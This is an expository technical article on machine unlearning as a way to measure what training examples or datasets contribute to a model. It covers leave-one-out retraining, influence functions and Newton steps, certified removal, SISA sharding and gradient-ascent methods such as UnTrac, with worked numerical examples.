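# Machine unlearning as a test of what training data contributes to a model

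## What a training example contributes to a model

Machine unlearning alters a trained model so that it behaves as though certain examples had never been in its training data. Computer scientists developed it largely for deletion requests, in which someone withdraws consent and the operator has to remove their data from the model as well as the database. Unlearning can also be used to measure what examples contributed to a model. If an operator can obtain the model that would have existed without them, their contribution is the difference between that model and the existing one. A company that pays for data wants this measurement to judge what a dataset was worth, and an engineer wants it to find the examples that made a model worse.

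A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. The *loss* measures how wrong the model's output is on an example. For a language model, it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The *gradient* of the loss lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased. Training takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient of their loss, moves each parameter slightly in the opposite direction, and repeats this thousands or millions of times.

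A training example affects the model through the steps in which it appeared, but its effect is not confined to particular parameters. Removing one example from step 500 slightly changes the parameters after that step, so training computes every later gradient at a slightly different point. By the end of the run, the example's effect has mixed with the effects of all the others, and nobody can identify it by inspecting the parameters.

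An auditor can compare the *full model*, which is trained on all the examples, with a *retrained model*, which is trained from scratch without the examples in question. Those examples are the *forget set*, and the rest are the *retain set*. The comparison uses a *score*, a number computed from each model, such as its loss on a test set. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines the influence of an example as the full model's score minus the retrained model's score, and the definition extends directly to groups of examples.

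One complication enters at once. Two training runs on identical data give two different models, because each run starts from random parameters and shuffles the examples into a random order. (A number called the seed fixes both.) Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat a training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, and the contribution then becomes a difference between averages. Write D for the whole training set, S for the forget set, D∖S for the retain set, A for the training procedure and s for the score:

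contribution of S = E[s(A(D))] − E[s(A(D∖S))]

Here E is the average over seeds. Strictly speaking, a contribution is therefore a property of a dataset and a training recipe, and an operator's model is only one of those the recipe could produce. The average can also miss changes in how much runs differ. In a small regression experiment, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal barely moved the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs.

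When the score is a loss, a helpful example has a negative contribution under this formula, because the full model has the lower loss. In *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, Isonuma and Titov (2024) therefore reverse the subtraction, so that a positive number means the removed data had been lowering the loss.

### The price of retraining, and the substitute

Removing one example, group or source at a time and keeping everything else is called *leave-one-out*. Doing this for each of a million examples takes a million and one training runs, and as many again for every further seed. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on estimating such effects at scale, reports an experiment on 1,024 short passages of Wikipedia text. The researchers trained GPT2-small, a small and now old language model, on all the passages, and then again without each of 50 passages picked at random.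 They repeated this with 50 seeds. Within each seed, all runs had the same starting parameters and order of examples, so they differed only in the missing passage. Even this toy problem took 2,550 training runs, and covering all 1,024 passages would have taken 51,250.

Many seeds are necessary because removing a single example from a large dataset usually changes the score less than changing the seed does. Mlodozeniec and colleagues think this noise largely explains why attribution methods do poorly on leave-one-out tests, because a method can predict the average effect well and still fail to match any one retrained model. Nobody runs such experiments on a frontier language model. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) say in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* that researchers evaluate attribution methods only at small scales because the evaluation requires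 repeated retraining.

Unlearning avoids retraining from scratch by modifying the existing full model until it is close to what retraining would have produced. The term dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang gave three reasons for unlearning in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. The first was privacy; by October 2014 Google had already removed 171,183 links under the European "right to be forgotten" ruling. The second was security, since an attacker who slips doctored examples into a malware detector's training data can make it miss malware. The third was usefulness. One of their colleagues lent his laptop to a friend who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the colleague's phone kept showing news about the show even after he deleted the search.

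Cao and Yang rebuilt several learning systems so that each model depended on its data only through a few stored sums, from which they could subtract a single example's share. Retraining Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, without one doctored sample took over a day, while unlearning that sample took less than a second. They measured no speed-up for a detector of malicious PDF files, because its largest dataset held only 65 files and starting the program took longer than learning.

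Cao and Yang judged their results against retraining, as later researchers have also had to. Their measure, "completeness", was the percentage of test inputs on which the unlearned system and the retrained one gave the same answer. It was 100% for three of the four systems and 99.4% for the fourth, a spam filter. Agreement of 99.4% may be too low for measuring what one message contributed, though it sounds reassuring for deletion. If removing the message would change the answer on only 0.1% of inputs, the original model, with nothing removed, would already agree with the retrained one on 99.9%. To measure a contribution, the errors of the unlearning have to be small compared with the effect of the removed data, and a high rate of agreement does not establish that.

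The idea of using deletion to measure the value of data is nearly as old as the field. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, started from an email in which UK Biobank, a medical database of half a million people, told researchers that some participants had withdrawn. They mentioned in passing that fast deletion could also help identify which datapoints are valuable to a model.

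### Exact removal and approximate unlearning

Cao and Yang counted unlearning as complete if its result agreed with *one* of the models that retraining might have produced. With random training this is too lenient, because a procedure could always land on the same freak model and still pass. Ginart and colleagues replaced it with a condition on distributions. Let U(A(D), S, D) be the *unlearned model*, the output of a procedure U that receives the full model, the forget set and the training data. *Exact removal* means that

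U(A(D), S, D) has the same distribution as A(D∖S).

Exact removal means that, over many runs, unlearning produces each kind of model exactly as often as retraining does. Retraining from scratch satisfies this trivially, so the only difficulty is doing it with less computation. Exact removal is ideal for the auditor because any score has the same average under both procedures, and the only error in the estimated contribution comes from using a finite number of seeds.

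Few procedures for large models achieve it, and most of the literature settles for *approximate unlearning*. The usual formal version comes from Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, who adapted a notion that Ginart and colleagues had borrowed from differential privacy, the theory of how to publish statistics without exposing any individual. It has two parameters, ε and δ, both zero or slightly above. For every set R of possible models, two inequalities must hold:

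Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

So every outcome must be about as likely after unlearning as after retraining. The factor e^ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small additional difference. If ε and δ are both zero, removal is exact. Suppose ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, and let R contain all the models that would classify a certain email as spam. If 20% of retrained models do so, then between 17.2% and 23.1% of unlearned models must do so too.

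A guarantee like that can be adequate for privacy, where the concern is that somebody might work out whether an example was in the training data, but it is loose for valuing data. The same two inequalities limit the average of any score that runs from 0 to 1, such as accuracy. If the retrained models average 90% accuracy, their error rate is 10%. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the unlearned models' average error rate can then be anywhere from 8.1% to 12.1%, which puts their average accuracy between 87.9% and 91.9%. A single example in a large dataset will hardly ever contribute enough to be detectable against a margin of about two percentage points either way, and a small group may not either. In practice, the unlearned models may be much closer to the retrained ones than the bound requires, but other evidence is needed to show that.

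Differentially private training adds randomness so that no single example can change the resulting model much. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that the full model is then already close enough to the retrained one, so unlearning a single example requires no action. A procedure that returns the full model unchanged therefore meets the (ε, δ) condition. This is a legitimate response to a deletion request, but it is useless for ranking examples because it gives every example an estimated contribution of exactly zero.

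*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives a general definition that suits the auditor better. It allows any measure of distance between the unlearned and retrained distributions, on parameters or on behaviour, and requires that distance to stay within a tolerance τ. An auditor can use the gap between the two average scores as the distance. The estimated contribution is then wrong by at most τ, and the auditor can check whether τ is small compared with the contribution. Showing that a procedure meets such a τ usually requires at least a few real retrainings.

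### Three decisions before any measurement

All of these definitions assume that the auditor has already decided what to remove, what to measure, and what "retraining" means. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes from recent work on attribution that researchers should distinguish the quantity they want to estimate from the approximation they use to estimate it. Two methods that disagree may be estimating different quantities.

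The unit of removal can be an example, a group of examples or a whole source, such as everything from one publisher. The choice matters most when data repeat. If a news article occurs in dozens of near-identical copies, removing any one copy changes almost nothing, although removing all of them might change a lot. The contributions of single examples therefore do not add up to the contribution of the group. Shapley values, which average a source's contribution over all the orders in which sources could be added, are one response to this. Larger units require fewer training runs, since leave-one-out for eight sources takes nine runs per seed, however many examples the sources contain. But removing more data moves the retrained model further from the full one, so an approximation has to reproduce a larger change. Cao and Yang warned that unlearning works better when the data to forget are few,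 and that retraining may be preferable for large removals.

What a training example contributes to a model depends on the score used to measure it. Isonuma and Titov trained a language model of 125 million parameters on eight text collections and measured how each collection affected the model's loss on toxic statements about minorities, sentences with stereotyped gender roles, and false answers to common questions. The collections differed widely in their effect on the toxic text, with Pile-CC (scraped web pages) and BookCorpus (books) standing out. The differences were small on the other two scores, so an auditor who looked only at false answers would have concluded that the choice of collection hardly mattered. A collection that lowers the loss on toxic text makes the model more likely to produce such text, so a lower loss is worse in this case.

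The last decision is how long to retrain the model, which gets less attention than it should. Because removing a source leaves less data, the retrained model can either make one pass through what remains, taking fewer training steps than the full model did, or take the same number of steps, with text from the other sources making up the difference. In earlier work on groups of examples, researchers trained the comparison model on whatever data remained. Isonuma and Titov object that this overstates the contribution of large sources, because a shorter training run makes a model worse regardless of which text was removed.

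In one set-up, the eight collections had different sizes. The full model trained on 320,000 text sequences, 8 per step, for 40,000 steps. Pile-CC supplied 96,000 of the sequences and Wikipedia 16,000, so a single pass lasts 28,000 steps without Pile-CC and 38,000 without Wikipedia. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every 1,000 missing steps raise the test loss by 0.01, regardless of which text is removed. Suppose also that losing Pile-CC's kind of text adds another 0.01, and losing Wikipedia's kind adds another 0.05.

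| Source removed | Steps in a single pass | Rise in loss, single pass | Rise in loss, 40,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC | 28,000 | 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Wikipedia | 38,000 | 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07 | 0.05 |

Pile-CC looks almost twice as valuable as Wikipedia with a single pass, but Wikipedia is five times as valuable as Pile-CC with equal steps. The two columns use the same data and differ only in what "without" means. Isonuma and Titov computed how much their real collections contributed to the toxicity score under both conventions. The single pass overstated the contributions of large collections, and equal steps removed the overstatement.

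They recommend equal steps because a developer with a fixed amount of compute wants to know which data to train on. This seems right for most questions about value, but it makes a source's measured value depend on what replaces it. A source scores near zero if the other sources contain similar text, which the comparison model sees more often than the full model did. The single pass suits a case where the developer had nothing else to train on and more repetition of the old data would not have helped. For a single example the choice hardly matters, since one sequence in this set-up is an eighth of one step. The formal definitions do not settle the choice. They refer to a training procedure A, which includes the number of steps, so two auditors can both demand exact removal and still have different retrained models in mind.

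### Removing examples or removing a concept

In recent years researchers have extended the word "unlearning" beyond deletion requests to include making a language model unable to help with weapons, erasing an artist's style from an image generator, and stopping a chatbot from discussing a set of novels. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the word covers two different problems. They propose using *untraining* for removing the effect of training on the particular examples in the forget set, and reserving *unlearning* for removing the whole concept or behaviour that those examples represent.

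Untraining a forget set and removing a concept are judged against different retrained models. For untraining, the standard is the model trained without the forget set, A(D∖S). For removing a concept, it is the model trained without any examples of that concept, whether or not they are in the forget set. The two standards coincide when the forget set contains all examples of the concept.

Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference between untraining and unlearning with a picture of a dataset of shapes that includes many circles and only a few stars. The full model gets every shape right. The forget set consists of two circles and one star. After perfect untraining, the model still gets the two removed circles right because it can learn about circles from those that remain, but it gets the removed star wrong because too few stars are left to learn from. After perfect unlearning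 of the concept "circle or star", the model gets all circles and stars wrong, including those outside the forget set.

Measuring what particular data contributed to a model requires untraining. In the picture, the two circles did not change the model's answers, and the star changed its answer for one shape. An auditor who removed the concept by mistake would credit these three examples with everything the model could do with circles and stars. With real data this error could be very expensive, for example if a publisher's few hundred medical articles were credited with all of a model's medical knowledge.

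A model that has forgotten an example should often still answer it correctly, depending on the rest of the data. Triantafillou and colleagues mention a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". A model can reproduce that label only if it trained on that image, so untraining should make the label disappear. The effect of an example on the model's answer to that same example is called its memorisation score. If the photograph is instead a correctly labelled cat among thousands of others, untraining should leave the model practically unchanged. Other examples also support the model's answers on many other inputs, and removing them should make those answers worse too.

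The two circles contribute nothing given that the other circles stay, but that doesn't make them worthless in every sense. Similarly, if an engineer finds only half of a set of doctored examples, untraining that half may correctly leave the harm in place, because a model retrained with the other half would still show it.

Researchers have not settled on terms. Yoon and colleagues make a similar distinction but want to reserve "machine unlearning" for matching a retrained model, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. The two groups disagree little on substance. Both object to results that report success without comparison to the right retrained model, and this objection is decisive for measuring contributions. Yoon and colleagues note that several language-model benchmarks count unlearning as successful when the model stops giving the reference answer. RWKU, a benchmark on removing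 real-world knowledge, has no retrained model for comparison. A model that refuses every question about the forget set can do very well on such a test, even though a retrained model might have answered some of those questions correctly from other data. An auditor who mistook the refusing model for the retrained one would credit the forget set with all the lost answers, including those the model could have given without it.

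## Removing data exactly, or with a proven limit on the error

For some models, the effect of removing an example can be calculated with simple arithmetic. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, is trained on the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 20, and has a loss of ½(θ − x)² on a number x. The total loss is lowest when θ is the mean of the training numbers, so training on all four gives θ = 8. Retraining without the 20 gives θ = 4, the mean of the other three. The 20 therefore contributed 8 − 4 = 4 to the parameter.

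Two approximations estimate the change from 8 to 4 without averaging again. Both divide the gradient of the removed example's loss, which is 8 − 20 = −12, by the *curvature*, the rate at which the gradient changes as θ changes, and add the result to 8. Each number adds 1 to the curvature. An *influence function* uses the curvature of all four numbers and gives 8 − 12/4 = 5. A *Newton step*, named after Newton's method for finding the lowest point of a function, uses the curvature of the three remaining numbers and gives 8 − 12/3 = 4, the exact answer. The influence function recovers only three quarters of the contribution because its curvature still includes the removed number.

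### Leaving one point out of a regression

Linear regression has an equally exact shortcut. Statisticians define the *leverage* h of an example as the amount by which the model's prediction for that example moves when its own target value rises by one unit. Leverage lies between 0 and 1, depends only on the inputs, and is larger for examples whose inputs are unusual. If the full model misses an example by a residual e, a model fitted without that example misses it by

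e / (1 − h).

In the example of the mean, every number has a leverage of 1/4 and the 20 has a residual of 12. The formula gives 12 / 0.75 = 16, which is the distance from 20 to the retrained model's 4. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 20* (2015) gives a matching formula for the coefficients. If X is the table of inputs, x the inputs of the removed example and β the fitted coefficients, then

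β without the example = β − (XᵀX)⁻¹ x · e / (1 − h).

A single fit therefore supplies the leave-one-out result for every example in the dataset.

These formulas predate machine unlearning by four decades. In *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, Cook (1977) used a deletion formula, which he credited to Beckman and Trussell (1974), to find which observations determined a fitted model. His measure, now called Cook's distance, is the squared distance between the coefficients with and without an observation, scaled by their statistical uncertainty. It equals t²/p · h/(1 − h), where p is the number of coefficients, t is the residual divided by its standard error, and h is the observation's leverage. An observation with t = 1 and a leverage of 0.9 has almost the same influence as one with t = 5.2 and a leverage of 0.25.

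So how poorly a model fits a data point is a bad guide to how much that point contributes. Cook applied the measure to yearly employment figures for 1947 to 1962. The model fitted 1956 worst, but removing that year hardly changed the model. The most influential year was 1951, the first full year of the Korean War, which could not have been identified from the residuals alone or the leverages alone.

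### The same two estimates for any convex loss

A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is also the lowest point overall. Logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no label, has such a loss. Practitioners usually add a *regularisation* term, which penalises large parameters and guarantees that the bowl curves upwards in every direction. Let θ̂ be the full model's parameters, g(S) the sum of the forget set's gradients at θ̂, and H(D) the *Hessian*, the matrix of the total loss's second derivatives, which describes its curvature. H(D∖S) is the Hessian without the forget set.

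The Newton step comes from looking for the point where the retain set's gradient is zero. At θ̂ the total gradient is zero, so the retain set's share of it must be −g(S). If the curvature stayed constant, moving the parameters by Δ would change that gradient by H(D∖S)Δ. Setting −g(S) + H(D∖S)Δ to zero gives

Newton step: Δ = H(D∖S)⁻¹ g(S).

To derive the influence function, fade the forget set out gradually by giving it a weight of 1 − t and letting t run from 0 to 1. Write θ(t) for the best parameters at each stage. Differentiating the condition that the gradient is zero gives H(D)θ′(0) = g(S) at the start of the fade. The influence function assumes that the parameters keep this initial speed to the end:

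Influence function: Δ = H(D)⁻¹ g(S).

The parameter does not keep changing at its initial rate as a data point loses weight. In the example with four numbers, θ(t) = (32 − 20t)/(4 − t), which falls at a rate of 3 at the start and 5.3 at the end. The fall speeds up because reducing the weight of the 20 also reduces the curvature.

An auditor can then compute the score at θ̂ + Δ and subtract it from the full model's score, or estimate the difference with less computation by multiplying Δ by the gradient of the score and reversing the sign. With that shortcut, the influence estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members, and one inverted Hessian works for every group. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) note in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that practitioners seldom use the Newton step at scale because it needs a new inverse for each forget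 set.

### Why the estimates drift apart for groups

The influence function and the Newton step differ only in which data they use to compute curvature, so the gap between them depends on how much of the curvature came from the forget set. If the forget set contributed a share α in every direction, the influence function's estimate is 1 − α times the Newton step. The estimate is about 1% too small when a random 1% of the data is removed, and about 25% too small when a random quarter is removed. Multiplying it by n/(n − k), where n is the number of examples and k the number removed, largely corrects this error.

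No such factor corrects the estimate for a group of similar examples. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) shows that if the forget set consists of k copies of one example, each with leverage h, the Newton estimate of the change in a prediction is the influence estimate divided by 1 − kh. (In logistic regression, the leverage includes a weight that is largest where the model is least certain.) In an invented example, one group has an influence of 1.0 and a total leverage of 0.1, so its Newton estimate is about 1.1. Another has an influence of 0.5 and a total leverage of 0.9, so its Newton estimate is 5. The influence function ranks the two groups in the wrong order because it doesn't account for how little the rest of the data can substitute for the second group.

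Koh and colleagues found that the influence function ordered groups by their effect much better than this on real data. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets, including spam filtering, hospital readmission and handwritten digits. From each dataset they removed 1,700 different groups, one at a time, covering 0.25% to 25% of the examples, and retrained after each removal. They built most of the groups from similar or jointly influential examples to make the influence function fail. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was still between 0.89 and 0.99, where 1 means identical order. The predicted sizes of the effects were often far off and usually too small. Newton steps came much closer to the actual effects, though they were visibly less accurate on the hospital data.

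They also estimated the value of individual crowdworkers' contributions to a dataset of sentence pairs. The predicted effects had rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.86 with the real ones, and the number of examples a worker had written did not predict their influence. An influence function looks adequate for deciding which sources to examine first, but it should not be used to price them.

Koh and colleagues could not explain why the Newton step did so well, because the bounds they could prove were too loose. Earlier bounds assumed a minimum amount of curvature everywhere, including at parameters far from either model. Regularisation does guarantee such a minimum, but at the strengths people use it is tiny, and the bounds depend on its inverse cube. With a typical strength they scale as k²n/d², where d is the number of parameters, so they get worse as the dataset grows. Rubinstein and Hopkins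 need conditions only near the end of the Newton step and along the path to it. They then worked out the errors for one case: logistic regression on independent, normally distributed inputs, with both k and d far below √n. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the distances between parameter vectors are:

| Distance | Random k examples | Worst k examples |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step to retrained model | kd / n² | (k² + kd) / n² |
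| Influence function to Newton step | (k^1.5 · d^0.5 + k^0.5 · d^1.5) / n² | (k² + k^0.5 · d^1.5) / n² |

For a million examples, 100 parameters and one random removal, the Newton step is off by about 10⁻¹⁰ and the influence function by about 10⁻⁹. Under the same assumptions, the removal itself moves the parameters by roughly √(kd)/n, or 10⁻⁵. Both errors are negligible compared with that change, so an auditor of single examples would have little reason to spend extra compute on the Newton step.

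However, these bounds cover only small removals. With a million examples, the number removed, k, has to stay well below 1,000, or 0.1% of the data. Koh and colleagues removed up to a quarter of the data, and an auditor may want to remove a whole publisher. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect similar scaling for larger random removals but have not proved it. Their bounds also limit the distance between parameters, and a small parameter error can still matter for a particular score if that score is sensitive to the direction of the error.

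As a compromise that takes little computation, they propose adding up the Newton steps for removing each example individually and multiplying the sum by n/(n − k). Estimates for single examples can still be added together, and the method's proven accuracy matches the Newton step's in the same setting. In a test on film reviews, it was substantially more accurate than the plain influence function, especially for large removals.

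### Certified removal and what its noise does

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, turned the Newton step into an unlearning procedure with a guarantee. They require the (ε, δ) condition to hold for every dataset and every removed example, and call this *certified removal*. For linear regression the Newton step satisfies it with ε and δ both zero, because a quadratic loss has constant curvature. For logistic regression the step stops slightly short of the minimum or beyond it, and a small gradient is left over. They prove that this leftover is at most

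4γC² / (λ²(n − 1)),

where C limits the gradient of any one example, γ limits how quickly the curvature changes, and λ is the strength of regularisation per example.

Even a small error can reveal that a deleted example was used in training. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which one weight is non-zero only if a certain example was in the training data. If unlearning shrinks that weight to 0.001 instead of 0, anyone who inspects the model can tell that the example was there, however close the model is to one trained without it.

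Their remedy is to add noise before training. The operator draws a random vector b and adds the term b·θ to the loss. If the Newton step then leaves a gradient u, the unlearned model is the exact minimum for a slightly different draw, b − u. When the noise is wide compared with u, b and b − u are almost equally likely, so an observer cannot reliably tell whether the model came from unlearning or from retraining. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, normally distributed noise needs a standard deviation of about 4.4 times the limit on the leftover gradient. The leftover gradients add up over successive removals, and once their total exceeds what the noise can hide, the operator has to retrain.

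The noise reduces accuracy. In recognising scenes in photographs, Guo and colleagues could remove over 10,000 examples before they needed to retrain, and each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for training, but test accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. Removing data this way therefore measures its contribution to the noisier, less accurate model.

How much error the noise adds to the estimated contribution depends on which models the auditor compares. In the example of the four numbers, adding bθ to the loss turns the full model into 8 − b/4 and the unlearned model into 4 − b/3, so their difference is 4 + b/12. If b has a standard deviation of 6, the estimated contribution of 4 has a standard deviation of 0.5, because both models share the same b and most of the noise cancels. If the auditor instead compares the full model with one retrained using a fresh draw of b, the noise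 doesn't cancel and the standard deviation is 2.5. A contribution of 0.4 would be hard to detect in the first comparison and practically impossible to detect in the second.

Other methods add fresh noise to the parameters after the removal, and this noise doesn't cancel either. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (He, Yang and Chang, 2025) describes this approach. Suppose the noise typically shifts the test loss by 0.01, while the removed example contributed 0.0001. You would need to average 40,000 draws to reduce the noise to half the size of the contribution.

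An auditor who works for the model's owner doesn't need to hide the deleted data from an adversary, and so can leave out the noise. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) covers only randomised procedures because nobody should be able to recover anything about the deleted data, but measurement doesn't require this privacy protection. The auditor should keep the limit on the leftover gradient. Dividing it by the smallest curvature the regularisation guarantees gives a limit on the distance to the retrained model's parameters, which in turn limits the error in the score. The limit on the score error is the tolerance τ that Yoon and colleagues ask for, and here it can be calculated without retraining.

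The limit may still be too loose to measure small contributions. Guo and colleagues derived a version that uses the actual data, and on handwritten digits it was several orders of magnitude tighter than the general formula, but still far above the actual error.

A certificate also has to refer to the right retrained model. A method from He and colleagues first estimates the leave-one-out value of each example, then removes harmful examples in full and helpful ones only in part. They report that the resulting model predicts better than a retrained one. An operator may prefer that model, but an auditor who used it in place of the retrained one would underestimate what the helpful examples contributed.

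### Sharded training

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, get exact removal for neural networks by changing how training works from the outset. Their method, SISA, stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. Divide the data at random into shards, with each example in one shard only.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, with no exchange of information between the models.
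3. Divide each shard into slices. Train on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2, and so on, saving the parameters before adding each new slice.
4. To make a prediction, let the models vote.

To remove an example, the operator finds the shard and slice that contain it, restores the parameters saved before that slice was added, and retrains from there without the example.

Suppose an operator has a million examples and would ordinarily train for 10 passes, processing 10 million examples in total. With 20 shards, each model gets 50,000 examples, split into four slices of 12,500. Training has four stages, each of which adds a slice and makes four passes over all the slices added so far. The stages therefore process 50,000, 100,000, 150,000 and 200,000 examples. The total is 500,000, the same as 10 ordinary passes over the shard.

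| Slice holding the removed example | Stages to repeat | Examples processed | Saving over full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4 | 500,000 | 20 times |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | 450,000 | 22 times |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 350,000 | 29 times |
| 4 | 4 | 200,000 | 50 times |

An average removal requires processing 375,000 examples, about 27 times fewer than full retraining. Nearly all of this reduction comes from the shards. Slicing alone can reduce the average amount of retraining by at most a factor of 1.5, however many slices the operator uses.

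The speed-up soon disappears when many examples are removed together. Twenty randomly placed examples fall into about 13 of the 20 shards on average, and 60 fall into about 19. Bourtoule and colleagues found no worthwhile speed-up when a batch contained more than three times as many removals as there were shards. With 20 shards and 50 slices, they measured a speed-up of 4.63 times for eight removals from a dataset of shopping records, while accuracy fell by under two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the speed-up for 39 removals was 1.36 times. The correct label was also among the top five predictions 19 percentage points less often, because each model was trained on too few pictures of each kind.

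Giving each source its own shard would work better for removing whole sources. The operator could then remove a source by ignoring one model's vote, without retraining. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts the method to remove a whole class of images.

The removal is exact, but it measures an example's contribution to a group of voting models, which could be very different from its contribution to an ordinary model trained on the same data. An ordinary network may memorise a photograph that is the only one of its kind and answer correctly because of it. Under SISA, only one model in 20 trains on the photograph and the others outvote that model, so the photograph's measured contribution to the answer is zero. SISA can also overstate a contribution, since an example that is redundant among a million may be one of the few of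 its kind among the 50,000 that one model trains on. Slicing distorts the measurement further. In the schedule above, training passes over an example in slice 1 sixteen times and over one in slice 4 only four times, so two identical examples can have different contributions because the shuffle put them in different slices.

### Ordinary deep networks

The Newton step and the influence function both assume that the full model is at the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss. A deep network's loss has many minima, and training normally stops before it reaches any of them exactly. In some directions the curvature is zero, so the Hessian has no inverse, and in others it can be negative, so a Newton step may increase the loss. The Hessian is also too large to write out in full. For a language model with only 125 million parameters, it has about 16 quadrillion entries. Modern influence methods for large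 models approximate it, and the bounds for convex losses don't cover these approximations.

Even an exact Newton step might lead to the wrong model. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that, for a non-convex loss that meets their local conditions, the step ends close to a local minimum of the loss on the retain set. They cannot prove that training would find that minimum. A network retrained from random parameters may reach a different one, and the average over such runs defines the contribution.

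Guo and colleagues state that their method does not support non-convex losses, so they keep most of the network fixed and apply certified removal only to a final linear layer. If the fixed part was trained on separate public data, the guarantee holds, and removal measures what an example contributed to the final layer. If the fixed part was trained on the same data, they train it with differential privacy, which limits an example's contribution through that part but doesn't measure it.

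SISA's guarantee holds for deep networks if the operator sharded the data before training. SISA can't be applied to a network that has already learned from all the data at once, because the only saved copy free of the forget set is the random starting point. The practical options are then to retrain the network without the forget set or to train it further to undo the forget set's effect, for instance by gradient ascent. No theorem limits how far the further-trained model can be from the retrained one.

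## Forgetting a dataset or group by further training

An auditor who wants to know what a dataset contributed to an ordinary neural network can copy the full model, train the copy until it has lost the dataset, and measure how far the score has moved. Most methods do this by minimising a loss with two terms:

forget term + λ · preservation term

The forget term falls as the model loses what it learned from the forget set. The preservation term is computed on examples from the retain set. It rises if the model's behaviour on them changes or gets worse, and λ sets the term's weight. The auditor needs a separate training run for each dataset or group, but each run is much shorter than retraining.

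The simplest forget term is the ordinary loss on the forget set with its sign reversed, which turns training into gradient ascent. In the earlier example of a one-parameter model trained on 2, 4, 6 and 20, the full model is 8 and the model retrained without the 20 is 4. The gradient of the 20's loss at 8 is −12, so one ascent step of size 1/3 lands exactly on 4. The calculation includes no criterion for stopping there, and the next two steps land on −1.3 and −8.4 because each step increases the distance from 20 by a third.

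A preservation term can stop the runaway but may not give the right answer. If the term is the loss on 2, 4 and 6, training settles at (12λ − 20)/(3λ − 1) for any λ above 1/3. That is −4 for λ = 1, 0.8 for λ = 2 and 3.4 for λ = 10. The result approaches 4 only when λ is so large that the forget term hardly matters. Another common preservation term penalises departures from the full model's outputs on the retain set. Those outputs already include any contribution from the forget set, so this term pulls the estimated contribution towards zero.

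When unlearning uses no information from the retain set, its result also depends on the order in which the model learned the datasets. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned five language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on four datasets, one after another. They changed only the position of one dataset in the sequence, then unlearned that dataset with the same procedure. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the answers to be forgotten by 14.9 when the model had learned them first, but by only 2.9 when it had learned them last. Unlearning also changed accuracy on school maths problems, and in the two largest models this change differed by 20 percentage points or more between orders.

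Yu and colleagues also proved that, for linear regression with more parameters than examples, gradient ascent makes two models trained in opposite orders diverge exponentially. In the one-parameter example, if two orders had left θ at 8.0 and 8.1, ten steps of size 1/3 would widen the gap from 0.1 to 1.8. Treating the order of the stages as part of the training recipe, so that each order has its own retrained model, helps only for a while, because the two retrained models stay a fixed distance apart while the unlearned ones keep separating. The proof does not cover methods that use the retain set.

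### UnTrac

Isonuma and Titov gave the first demonstration on language models that unlearning can estimate what a dataset contributed. Their method, UnTrac, is gradient ascent with no preservation term. It starts from the full model's parameters θ₀ and takes T steps on batches z₁, z₂ and so on from the forget set:

θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ + η ∇L(zᵢ, θᵢ₋₁)

Here L is the loss, ∇L its gradient, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. The estimate is the rise in the loss on a test set:

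contribution ≈ L_test(θ_T) − L_test(θ₀)

With a single step, UnTrac reduces to a familiar estimate. If the step is small, the test loss changes by roughly the test gradient times the change in the parameters:

L_test(θ₁) − L_test(θ₀) ≈ ∇L_test · (θ₁ − θ₀) = η ∇L_test · ∇L_forget

The last expression is the dot product of the two gradients. It is positive when a step that makes the model worse on the forget set also makes it worse on the test set. Researchers use this product, called GradDot, for data attribution without unlearning anything. If the single step were a Newton step, the result would be an influence function. UnTrac takes thousands of steps and recomputes the gradient at each one, so it can capture changes that the first gradient doesn't reflect.

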